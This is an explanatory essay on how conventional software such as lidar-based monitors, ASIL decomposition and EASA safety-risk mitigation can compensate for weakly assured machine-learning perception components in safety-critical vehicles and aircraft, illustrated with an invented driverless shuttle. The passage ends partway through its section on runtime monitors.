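# Using conventional software to make up for weak assurance of machine-learning components

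## Why machine-learning components fall short of safety assurance

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include car brakes, flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and ventilators. Engineers now build parts of such systems by machine learning (ML), which means training a program, usually a neural network, on a large set of examples until its outputs match them closely enough. An *ML component* is a part whose behaviour was learned from data. A *conventional component* is hardware or software that people designed to an explicit specification, with nothing learned from data.

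*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a component meets its safety requirements. Engineers know how to get it for conventional components but often cannot get it for ML components. One response is to leave the ML component unproven and surround it with conventional parts that check its output, limit its actions or take over from it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, covers this arrangement and two others, in which AI works inside the safety function itself or helps engineers develop one.

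In an invented example, with illustrative numbers throughout, a small driverless shuttle carries passengers round a business park at up to 25 km/h, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain. These conditions make up its *operating domain*, for which engineers designed it and an authority approved it. A neural network detects obstacles in a camera feed, and the driving software steers and brakes on the network's output. A conventional program runs alongside the network and checks the path for solid objects using a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the program finds an obstacle that the network has missed, it triggers an emergency brake.

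### From hazards to a safety case

Safety engineers aim to make risk tolerable, not to eliminate it. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting.

Work begins with *hazard analysis*, in which engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and rate each one. The shuttle has two obvious hazards: it may fail to brake for a person, or it may brake hard for nothing and throw standing passengers to the floor. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) identified the same two hazards for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system with a learned pedestrian detector that they built in a simulator and published with its safety documents. They rated a missed pedestrian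 as the more severe hazard but also the more controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking", or braking for nothing, as slightly less severe but almost impossible for a driver to counteract. The shuttle has no driver, so its designers cannot rate a missed pedestrian as controllable on those grounds.

Each hazard leads to a *safety requirement*. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent; the "if" covers missed pedestrians and the "only if" covers ghost braking. For the shuttle, suppose the designers can tolerate missing one in every million obstacles that call for braking.

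Engineers then assign the requirement an *integrity level*, a grade that sets how rigorously they must develop the parts that fulfil it. Road vehicles use ASIL A to D, with D the strictest, industrial plants use SIL 1 to 4, and aircraft use DALs, with A the strictest. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reports that this road-vehicle safety standard strongly recommends graceful degradation for software at ASIL C, meaning that the system drops to a reduced but safe service after an error. At ASIL D, the standard adds independent parallel redundancy. A driverless vehicle that can hit people would probably be graded at or near ASIL D.

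Development follows the *V-model*, whose steps run down one arm of the letter and up the other. On the way down, the shuttle's engineers split the requirement into separate ones for the detector, the lidar program and the brake, turn these into designs, and write the code at the bottom. On the way up, they test each level against the requirement at the same height. They test the lidar program alone, then the program with the brake, then the whole shuttle on a track where a dummy steps off the kerb. They work in this order because an error found late costs far more to fix than one found while setting the requirements.

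The *safety case* uses the results as evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The shuttle's top claim would be that it is safe enough in this business park and these weather conditions. Narrower claims would support it, each backed by test records, analyses or reviews. *CUBICS* (2026), a framework for estimating how well ML components perform in particular situations, describes industrial safety cases as a mixture of figures for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest. Even a narrow use can require many documents. Borg and colleagues produced 34 separate artefacts for one detector that faced at most one pedestrian at a time, on a rural road, in clear daylight.

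### Where confidence in ordinary software comes from

All this works well for a component like the lidar program. Its specification might require it to command full braking within a tenth of a second if, in two successive scans, five or more laser returns lie in the shuttle's path, at least 20 cm above the road and closer than 15 m. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls this an actionable specification. Formally, given a starting condition ψ and a requirement φ, a program S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. Such a specification determines which outputs are right and wrong for every permitted input, so a tester can write down the expected result before running the test.

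Confidence in conventional software comes from several practices. Reviewers trace each requirement to code and each piece of code to a requirement, which exposes unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Programmers follow conservative rules, and safety-critical projects often forbid recursion and dynamic memory allocation because they make time and memory use hard to bound. Testers measure coverage, the share of the program's structure that their tests have exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, the DO-178C guidelines require "modified condition/decision coverage". The tests must exercise every entry and exit point, every outcome of each decision and every value of each condition within a decision, and they must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The lidar program's decision to brake depends on only a few conditions, so a few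 test cases are enough, and a reviewer can check each one against the specification.

None of this yields a probability of failure. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that civil aviation sets failure probabilities for hardware, but its software guidelines deliberately avoid them. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, not at random as hardware does, so the assurance level determines how hard engineers must search for mistakes.

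### When the specification is a set of examples

Nobody can write that kind of specification for the shuttle's camera network, because no known rule over pixel values captures "detect every pedestrian". Salay and colleagues suspected that no complete specification for recognising a pedestrian exists, because people seem to grasp such categories partly through examples. Engineers therefore supply many thousands of example images in which someone has drawn a box round each person. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) cite a slogan for this practice, "data is the new specification", in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

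The substitution damages almost every step of the older method. The examples specify the right output only for the images they contain, and the shuttle will never see exactly those images again. Engineers can trace a requirement to a group of images, but not to any one of the network's millions of numerical weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage loses its meaning, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can score 100 per cent. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40 per cent of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to ML components at all. The rule against reusing a variable name, for instance, has no counterpart in a network.

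Engineers can still specify part of a machine-learning component by stating what its data must contain and checking that it does. Borg and colleagues required images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, at every angle, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and they generated 4,928 simulated scenarios to match. Engineers can also add partial rules, such as Salay and colleagues' suggestion to reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. But the central requirements on SMIRK's detector allow for error. It may miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m, and its accuracy within 80 m must reach 93 per cent. These figures are less worrying because the detector has several chances to detect each person, but no one would write requirements for a brake controller that allowed for such errors.

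Machine learning is hard to assure mainly when it is used for perception, where conventional software offers no effective alternative. Goodloe gives ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as an example of a use that does not pose this problem. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can state what a learned version should do and check whether it does.

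Since no process can show a perception network to be free of mistakes, it needs a failure probability as well as a rigorous process. This may look odd, because a trained network that has stopped learning is as deterministic as any other program and gives the same answer to the same image every time. Its failures resemble chance because the surroundings determine which images arrive. Pai defines the probability of failure as

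Pr(*f*(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1<sub>f</sub>(x) · Pr<sub>X</sub>(x)

where *f* is the network, y is the correct output for input x, 1<sub>f</sub>(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it does not, and Pr<sub>X</sub>(x) is the frequency of x in operation. The sum runs over all inputs. An error rate is thus a fact about a network in a place. Move the shuttle to a street with a school, change nothing in its software, and the rate changes, because small children now turn up more often. Nothing has malfunctioned when the network then misses a child. Bensalem and colleagues class such cases as functional insufficiencies, which fall under a separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448.

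According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will at first accept no ML parts at the two strictest levels, A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft industry guideline for learned components in aircraft, also covers nothing stricter than level C.

### The National Academies findings

The National Academies committee described the difficulties in eight findings, 3-1 to 3-8. These findings are expert judgements about engineering practice rather than results of new experiments, but the mechanisms behind them are well understood.

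In Finding 3-1, the committee calls the error rates of ML components significant and traces them to two sources. Some errors occur because the signal is missing part of the scene, as when a parked van hides a child or rain blurs the image. The rest come from the statistical nature of learning. Training minimises the average error over all the examples, so a network can score well by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones, which are often dangerous. In Finding 3-8, the committee concludes that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards for this reason, and that developers must redesign them to maintain a verified level of accuracy across the whole operating domain.

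*Distribution shift*, a mismatch between the training data and the data a component receives in service, can lower even a good average performance. The committee describes three causes. The training images may leave out part of the operating domain, such as low winter sun. They may come from a simulator that differs from the real road. Or the mix of cases may change, so that something rare in training becomes common in service. Distribution shift occurs in medical imaging when developers train a system on patients at a university hospital and then install it in a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

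According to Finding 3-3, many of these systems work in an open world, where new kinds of object appear even inside the operating domain, so they need an "outer loop" of detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining. Detecting novelties is hard because a network learns only features that help with its training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in features that didn't matter during training, the network will represent it as familiar. Testing a novelty detector is also difficult, because an engineer who has examples of a novelty will usually want to train on them, after which they are no longer novel. The committee suggests holding some back for the test. The resulting error estimate then assumes that these novelties resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment, according to Finding 3-7. The same finding applies to detectors that judge whether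 the vehicle has left its operating domain. This is perhaps the most serious of the eight for a safety case, which needs its evidence before the shuttle carries anyone.

Two findings concern properties that ordinary tests do not reveal. Finding 3-6 calls for tests that detect spurious correlations, such as the one in a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Finding 3-5 calls for calibrated uncertainty, meaning that 99 per cent of the objects the network rates as 99 per cent likely to be pedestrians should be pedestrians. The rest of the system can then allow for the uncertainty, as Finding 3-2 recommends, for example by slowing the vehicle and checking again when the network is uncertain about a shape 100 m ahead.

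Under Finding 3-4, designers should specify how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. To set the amount, they plot a learning curve of accuracy against the quantity of data and choose a target on it. The committee adds that this choice trades the cost of collecting data, and the resulting error rate, against the cost and complexity of mitigating errors elsewhere in the design. This implies that designers can mitigate an ML component's errors elsewhere instead of collecting more data to reduce them. Suppose that the shuttle's network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and that each halving of this rate takes ten times as much data (again an illustrative figure). Reaching one in a million would take about ten halvings, and a lidar program would be cheaper than collecting the roughly ten billion times as much data they require.

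### Performance shortfall and assurance shortfall

An ML component can be "not good enough" in two ways. One is a *performance shortfall*, in which the component errs more often than the system can tolerate. The shuttle's network, for example, misses one obstacle in 1,000, while the requirement is at most one in a million. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent, which they call excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems can reach under current standards. They consider the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, because the first rate is per image and engineers usually state the second per hour of operation, and 5 per cent is a dated benchmark score. But even an error rate a hundred times lower would be more than five orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁹.

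In an *assurance shortfall*, the component may be good enough, but the available evidence is not enough to establish that. Pai's worked example is close to a pure case. A taxiing aircraft uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs, and a network examines twelve successive images of each sign. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. If errors in the twelve images are independent, a binomial calculation shows that the system meets this target even when the network misses the sign in one image out of ten. A decent network may well satisfy this modest requirement.

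Proving it is another matter. The calculation breaks down at a miss rate of about 0.124 per image, so Pai takes half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124 as the tolerance ε = 0.012, accepts a chance δ = 0.001 that the measured rate is off by more than that, and applies a standard bound on the number of test samples:

η ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ) ≈ 26,393

The samples must be independent and come from a representative distribution, but successive video frames are not independent. If glare hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where all twelve frames fail together, the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts this objection for testing and defends the independence assumption only for setting the target; engineers must then verify the network on realistic, correlated data. This example concerns an alert whose failure is rated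 as minor in the assessment. The number of samples required grows with the square of the precision, so a tolerance ten times finer requires a hundred times as many.

The two shortfalls need different remedies. To fix a performance shortfall, developers have to reduce the number of dangerous outputs that reach the shuttle's brakes and steering, whether through better sensors, more training or a second component that catches the errors. More testing would only measure the miss rate more precisely. An assurance shortfall calls for more evidence or a design that depends on less of it. Developers can gather evidence in what *CUBICS* describes as shadow mode, where the component processes real traffic without influencing the vehicle. But to show a miss rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, the shuttle's network would have to handle about three million independent obstacles without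 a miss. At one obstacle an hour, a hundred shuttles running ten hours a day would need about eight years, and any retraining along the way would put the earlier results in doubt.

A second neural network might reduce the misses, but it would also lack a specification, and engineers would then have two components to justify. The lidar program could help with both shortfalls, because it catches some of the network's misses and engineers know how to demonstrate that it is correct. Safety standards allow this kind of compensation under certain conditions, though the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that conventional software cannot check some judgements. It must therefore be established whether conventional components can make up the difference between what the system needs and what an ML component delivers, or what engineers can prove about it, and if so, what requirements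 the whole system must then satisfy.

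## Dividing a safety requirement between learned and conventional parts

Safety standards allow engineers to offset a weaker component with a stronger one. If either of two independent components can prevent an accident, the accident happens only when both fail, so engineers may develop at least one of them less strictly than they would a single component. The shuttle's camera network could then lack the evidence required for ASIL D, provided that the lidar program has that evidence.

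### ASIL decomposition in cars

ISO 26262 sets out a procedure for this trade, *ASIL decomposition*. Engineers start from a safety requirement and the ASIL that the hazard analysis gave it. They find two elements of the design that can each fulfil the requirement alone, and write a separate requirement for each. They choose a pair of levels from a fixed list, show that the elements are sufficiently independent, and test the combined system at the original ASIL. For an ASIL D requirement, the permitted pairs are:

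- ASIL D and QM
- ASIL C and ASIL A
- ASIL B and ASIL B

QM stands for quality management, which means ordinary competent development with no added safety measures. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so B(D) marks a component at ASIL B that shares an ASIL D requirement. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, every permitted pair adds up to 4. This sum is a convention based on engineering judgement. Software at a given ASIL has no specified failure rate, so nobody can check the sum by multiplying probabilities. The split covers only development mistakes, and the targets for random hardware failures do not change.

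Sufficient independence means that a fault in one element cannot spread to the other and that no single cause can disable both. Engineers look for shared causes, such as a power supply, a processor, a compiler or a misread requirement, and must remove each plausible one or control it with a measure that meets the original ASIL. Two copies of the same program do not count as independent, because they contain the same mistakes. Two separately trained networks may not be much better. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites research by Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Obstacle detectors differ from language models, but those trained on similar images could well miss the same people.

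The ML component avoids an ASIL only when ASIL D is paired with QM. Under the other two pairings, engineers would have to develop the network to ASIL A, B or C, but Salay and colleagues found that many of the software techniques in ISO 26262 do not apply to it. The standard also recommends that when one element guards another, the guard should receive the higher level, since it is usually smaller and simpler. That suits the shuttle, but the conventional lidar program must still meet ASIL D in full, as if the network did not exist.

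### Splitting the shuttle's braking requirement

Suppose that the shuttle must not hit an obstacle in its path, and that this requirement has ASIL D. The designers choose D plus QM, with these illustrative requirements:

| Part | What it must do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network and driving software | Detect an obstacle at least 31 m ahead and bring the shuttle to a gentle stop | QM(D) |
| Lidar and lidar program | Command full braking within 0.1 s if two successive scans each contain five or more returns in the path, at least 20 cm above the road and closer than 15 m | ASIL D(D) |
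| Brake and its power supply | Apply the harder of the two braking commands | ASIL D |
| Braking limiter | Stop the driving software from braking harder than 2 m/s² | ASIL B |

The designers first check that the lidar program can fulfil the whole requirement alone. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers 6.9 m each second. If two scans take 0.2 s, the program 0.1 s and the brake 0.3 s to take hold, the shuttle travels 4.2 m before it slows. At a deceleration of 5 m/s² it needs another 4.8 m, so it stops in 9 m, well inside the program's 15 m. At that speed, no software can stop the shuttle in time if a person steps out 5 m ahead, so the designers must turn part of the original requirement into a speed limit near parked cars and doorways.

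The height threshold is a more awkward problem because a small child lying on the road may be less than 20 cm high. Only the network could then detect the child, and it has no ASIL, so the split is invalid for such obstacles. The designers would have to lower the threshold and accept more needless stops for kerbs and speed bumps, or find another conventional sensor.

Both channels act through one brake, so the brake has no redundancy and keeps ASIL D. The designers could give the lidar program its own processor and power supply, but rain could still impair both channels at once, because it blurs camera images and scatters laser light. The designers must show that the lidar program still works in the heaviest rain that the operating domain permits, and keep the shuttle off the road in heavier rain.

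The table includes the limiter because of the other hazard, unnecessary braking. Suppose this hazard is rated ASIL B. If the network reported an obstacle that was not there, the driving software could brake hard enough to throw passengers to the floor, and software at QM must not be able to cause that by itself. A simple conventional limit on its braking removes the danger, but it also prevents the driving software from stopping in time for someone who steps out 12 m ahead. This is tolerable under D plus QM, because the lidar program meets ASIL D alone. Under B plus B, only one component, at ASIL B, would protect that person.

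None of these levels determines how many obstacles each part may miss. The designers must divide the target of one miss in a million between the parts as a separate step, and how they divide it depends on how often both parts miss the same obstacle.

### Independent members of an aircraft function

Aircraft designers follow ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. For each failure, they identify the "members", the functions or items whose errors would together cause it. A member whose error alone could cause a catastrophe needs level A. If a catastrophe would take errors in several independent members, the designers may develop either one of them to level A or two to level B. Each remaining member must meet the level that its own errors would justify, and at least level C.

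That floor is the main difference from cars, where a component at QM may be paired with one at ASIL D. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and the draft guideline ARP6983/ED-324 currently cover learned components only up to level C. A learned member at C could therefore work beside a conventional member at A, but two members at B would not help, because the learned one would exceed that limit. Even level C is available only if an error in the learned member, while the conventional one is working, would have no more than "major" effects, the middle grade of severity.

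ARP4754B distinguishes two forms of independence. Functions are independent if they have different requirements, as with wheel brakes and thrust reversers, which both slow an aircraft on the runway. Items are independent if separate teams develop them in different ways, such as with different hardware or programming languages. If two teams write different programs to the same requirements, a mistake in those requirements can make both programs fail. In that case, designers may lower the assurance level of the individual programs but must still develop the function's requirements to level A. The shuttle's network and lidar program would be fairly independent by these definitions, since one classifies images and the other counts laser returns.

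### What EASA accepts in place of evidence

ISO 26262 and ARP4754B give general rules for splitting a requirement. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), sets objectives specific to ML for *learning assurance* (evidence about the data, the training and the tests) and *explainability* (information that lets people understand the system's outputs). Some applicants will meet these objectives only in part, because it may not be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough.

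Objective SRM-01 requires the applicant to decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, called "safety risk mitigation". The applicant should consider how much the evidence covers, any in-service experience, how much authority the AI has and how critical its function is. If the layer is needed, the applicant provides it under SRM-02. One acceptable way is to monitor the ML component's output, make the AI-based system passive when the output is unacceptable, and recover using a traditional backup. The applicant must include the added functions in the safety assessment, which may require them to be independent of the ML component.

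EASA allows this mitigation only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics objectives. The limit makes sense because a monitor catches only the dangers its designers had in mind. If the shuttle's engineers had never identified unnecessary braking as a hazard, they would not have added the limiter. An attacker who can alter the network may be able to alter the lidar program too, and an emergency brake does not make up for careless handling of passengers' data. EASA is much vaguer about how large a gap a monitor can fill. It says the protection should be "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown", but gives no equivalent of the ISO 26262 list of pairs.

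In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme division of work, in which the network needs no assurance of its own. They used simplified versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, for which a table already lists the correct advice at every point on a grid of positions and speeds. The full table is too large for current avionics, so they trained small networks to reproduce it. They then ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In flight, a conventional program would check this table of corrections first and use the network's answer only if it found no entry.

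For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks gave the right advice at 99.65 per cent of about 2.15 million points, which left roughly 7,500 for the table. The whole system took up 4.76 MiB. The version for vertical manoeuvres needed 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the table, while a system with no networks would need at least 4 GiB. A worse network would only make the table longer. Christensen and colleagues therefore argue that the design meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives outright, including the requirement to bound errors on new inputs.

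The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Between them, the program rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate. A version for the full operating range of ACAS X would also be far larger. More importantly, the method requires a complete list of inputs with correct answers. The shuttle's designers have no such list for camera images, so they cannot know in advance which of the network's answers to replace.

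### The state of EASA's rules

Issue 02 is not binding. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which was open for consultation until February 2026. A second notice is to connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to systems that work with little or no human involvement. Both documents are proposals, and aviation still has no binding rules on when a conventional backup can stand in for evidence about an ML component.

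The limit on safety risk mitigation seems likely to remain. EASA based the rulemaking on Issue 02. The training company CAE told Halldale that the notice requires a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone applies to use AI in aviation. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 03 requires applicants to complete the safety, security and ethics assessments in full, while the depth of the other work depends on how critical the system is. Those assessments would then have no gap for a monitor to fill. Neither article mentions an exception for systems with a conventional backup, but neither quotes the Issue 02 limit.

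The proposals also limit where conventional software can make up for weak assurance of a learned part. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would not permit learning during operation. The notice excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone website 120magl. If EASA treats the learned part and its conventional backup as one system, this exclusion could rule out even a learned part at level C paired with a conventional one at level A.

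Proposed Issue 03 would add another way to lower the requirement, this time without a backup. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that an EASA board could reduce an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. This would be a considerable change, because certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents the equipment prevents.

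### AI outside the safety function

Industrial engineers often avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. A learned controller might run a chemical mixer while a conventional trip cuts the power if the pressure gets too high. ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, treats this as one of its main arrangements. Engineers develop the trip under IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, and assign a SIL to the trip but not to the controller.

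The controller still matters because it determines how often the trip has to act. TR 5469 therefore separates AI that can indirectly affect a safety function from AI that cannot affect it because it is segregated and its behaviour is limited. The shuttle's network is in the first group. If the shuttle meets one obstacle an hour and the network misses one in 1,000, the lidar program must act alone about once every 1,000 hours, or once every 100 days if the shuttle runs ten hours a day. IEC 61508 classes more than one demand a year as high demand, so engineers must state the shuttle's target in dangerous failures per hour. If a retrained network missed one obstacle in 100, these demands would be ten times as frequent. The designers therefore need to set an upper limit on the network's miss rate, even though the network formally has no safety role.

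Under IEC 61508, engineers may not assume that a controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours unless they develop it as a safety system. For safety systems, the standard allows a form of decomposition in which two independent elements with the same capability can together count as one level higher, so two at SIL 2 can serve a SIL 3 function. Engineers may use this step only once, and an element without a rating does not count.

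TR 5469 describes arrangements in which the conventional part takes over when a detector finds a problem, keeps the system's behaviour within fixed limits, or works in parallel as a diverse channel. But the report contains no requirements, as the safety consultancy exida notes, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been turning the report's guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

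ISO published PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. According to exida's outline, one clause covers how to derive safety requirements for AI, and the next covers the choice of AI technology, along with architectural and development measures. Carmakers use PAS 8800 alongside ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and the list of ASIL pairs remains in ISO 26262. A PAS (publicly available specification) is provisional, and ISO must review it after three years and eventually convert it into a full standard or withdraw it.

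The aviation guideline, ED-324, is at an earlier stage. EUROCAE, the European body that develops it with SAE, opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and it was still a draft when Tan wrote in October 2026. The draft defines a life cycle for the learned part of a system, from requirements and data to verification. Designers would still use ARP4754B to decide how much of an aircraft-level requirement to assign to that part.

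### From the vehicle's requirement to the network's

A level such as QM(D) does not give the people who train the network a target. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, fills this gap. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK. The first two of its six stages deal with requirements.

In the first stage, engineers use the system's safety requirements, architecture and operating environment to work out what the ML component must contribute. They account for redundancy, so the ML component can have a lighter requirement if a conventional component provides some of the protection. For the shuttle, they would start from the gentle stop. At 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 12 m to stop from full speed, plus 3.5 m if the driving software takes half a second to react. It should also stop before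 the obstacle comes within 15 m, or the lidar program will brake hard unnecessarily. These distances add up to 30.5 m, which is rounded up to 31 m in the table. If the designers later extended the lidar program's zone to 20 m, the network would have to detect obstacles at 36 m.

In the second stage, engineers restate this requirement as requirements they can test on a network. Some are performance requirements. If the camera takes ten images a second and an obstacle comes into view at 45 m, the network has about twenty images before the 31 m mark. The driving software might need the network to detect the obstacle in at least five of them, with an error in sideways position of no more than 30 cm. Others are robustness requirements, under which the same figures must hold in low sun and light rain, and for people who are crouching, using a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle. The engineers then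 have to argue in the safety case that a network that meets all these requirements would also meet the original one.

That argument is usually the weakest part of the derivation. Misses tend to occur in consecutive images, as Pai found with taxiway signs, so a good score per image does not guarantee that each person will be detected in five out of twenty images. Engineers can check this only on whole sequences of images, which are more expensive to collect than single images.

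### Whether an unassured part can share a requirement

The standards bodies devised decomposition for parts that engineers could assure individually. They cannot do this for a neural network that processes camera images, because without a complete specification nobody can show that it fulfils its half of a requirement. Critics can therefore object that an ASIL assigned to the network means little, and that a split relying on that rating only appears to reduce the risk.

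This is a convincing objection to B plus B. Tan's framework for AI in engineering work also supports it, because it treats deterministic checks, statistical tests and human judgement as different kinds of guarantee with no common scale. If that is right, engineers cannot add a network's test scores to a lidar program's verification records and call the total ASIL D.

D plus QM is easier to defend because the safety argument does not have to rely on the network. As Tan explains, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some components will have only weak assurance, and want the architecture to compensate with a strongly assured guard or a diverse second component. Regulators already reason similarly about engineering tools. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. The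 effort should depend on how much people rely on the AI.

However, the lidar program must then meet the target of one miss in a million on its own. ASIL D gives good reason to believe that the program does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. Tan cites Zave and Jackson's point that a specification satisfies a requirement only together with facts about the world. The lidar program counts five laser returns as an obstacle, which works only if every person in the shuttle's path reflects that many. Someone in dark, wet clothing might reflect fewer. The program would then miss a person without malfunctioning, just as the network does, and ISO 21448 would apply to both.

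Suppose that such cases cause the lidar program to miss one obstacle in 10,000. That is 100 times the target rate, so the designers also need the network, and they must show that it misses no more than one obstacle in 100. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need about 300 obstacles without a miss. A hundred shuttles would meet that many in three hours, whereas showing that the network misses no more than one in a million would take them eight years. The designers can multiply the two miss rates to get one in a million only if the lidar program does as well on the obstacles that the network misses as on all the others. They cannot check this with a test in which the network misses nothing.

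## Checking a learned component's output with conventional software

The shuttle's lidar program is a *monitor*, a component that checks at runtime whether an ML component's output or proposed action is acceptable. A monitor can make a *missed detection*, accepting a dangerous output, or a *false intervention*, rejecting an acceptable one and making the shuttle brake unnecessarily. Monitors range from a few lines of code that compare a number with a limit to complete obstacle detectors backed by a mathematical proof. The stronger ones catch more errors mainly because they use information about the road that does not come from the network.

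### Checks on the output alone

Range and rate limits are the simplest check. Suppose the shuttle's camera can see 60 m ahead and takes ten images a second. A monitor can reject any obstacle that the network reports at 200 m. It can also reject any reported distance that changes too fast, such as a drop from 30 m to 22 m between images for a parked van, because the shuttle covers only 0.7 m in that time at full speed. The monitor needs only the last two outputs and a few constants, and a reviewer can verify all of its code. But the monitor accepts every wrong value within the limits.

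Engineers can set limits on the operating conditions too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the image unless the aircraft is inside a defined approach cone, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10°. Engineers can verify and certify such rules, but the network can still misjudge where the runway is when the aircraft is well inside the cone.

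Another check tests whether the output is consistent over time. The monitor stores the last second or so of outputs and flags an error if a person vanishes from the middle of the road or a cyclist turns into a van. This catches errors that come and go. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In one, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person, which a consistency check might have caught. In the other three, the vehicles failed to detect a truck, a crash barrier and a semi-trailer, respectively. A consistency check cannot catch an obstacle that the network misses in every image, because the outputs still agree with one another.

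A monitor can also check whether detections are physically plausible. Given the camera's height and angle, it can use the point where a reported pedestrian's feet meet the road to calculate how far away the person is, and then how tall. It can reject a pedestrian who comes out at 4 m tall or hovers above the road, but a life-size figure on a poster would pass. Deleting implausible detections can also make the shuttle miss a real obstacle, because the "4 m pedestrian" may be a worker on a ladder. A rejection should therefore make the shuttle more cautious and never remove an obstacle from its map.

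None of these checks can detect that the network has missed a person, because the network then produces no box, distance or label for the monitor to test. The checks therefore suit the shuttle's lesser hazard, braking for nothing, much better than its worse one, failing to brake for a person.

### Comparison with another sensor

To find an obstacle that the network has missed, a monitor needs its own measurements of the road. The shuttle's lidar program has such measurements and compares them with the network's list of obstacles.

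Conventional software can do this because its task is much easier than the network's. Bansal and colleagues worked out that the program need not tell a pedestrian from a bollard, since the shuttle must avoid both, or find an object hidden behind another, since a vehicle that stops short of the first will not reach the second. Reporting an obstacle as closer than it is delays the shuttle but causes no collision. Only overestimates of distance are dangerous, and Bansal and colleagues capped them at 10 cm plus 5 per cent of the true distance. For each obstacle, the program then needs only a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross.

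The comparison misses an error when neither sensor reveals the obstacle. For example, a sheet of glass may be invisible to the lidar and hard for the network to recognise. The comparison also covers only the existence and position of objects, so the two lists still agree if the network detects a cyclist but wrongly predicts that the cyclist will stay at the kerb. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that an extra sensor used purely for monitoring is not always worth its price in a production vehicle.

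A comparison like this depends on the second detector, and some obstacles may reflect too few laser pulses for the lidar program to react. Measuring how rarely that happens would again take millions of obstacles. It is better to prove which obstacles the program is guaranteed to detect.

### A detector with a proved detection region

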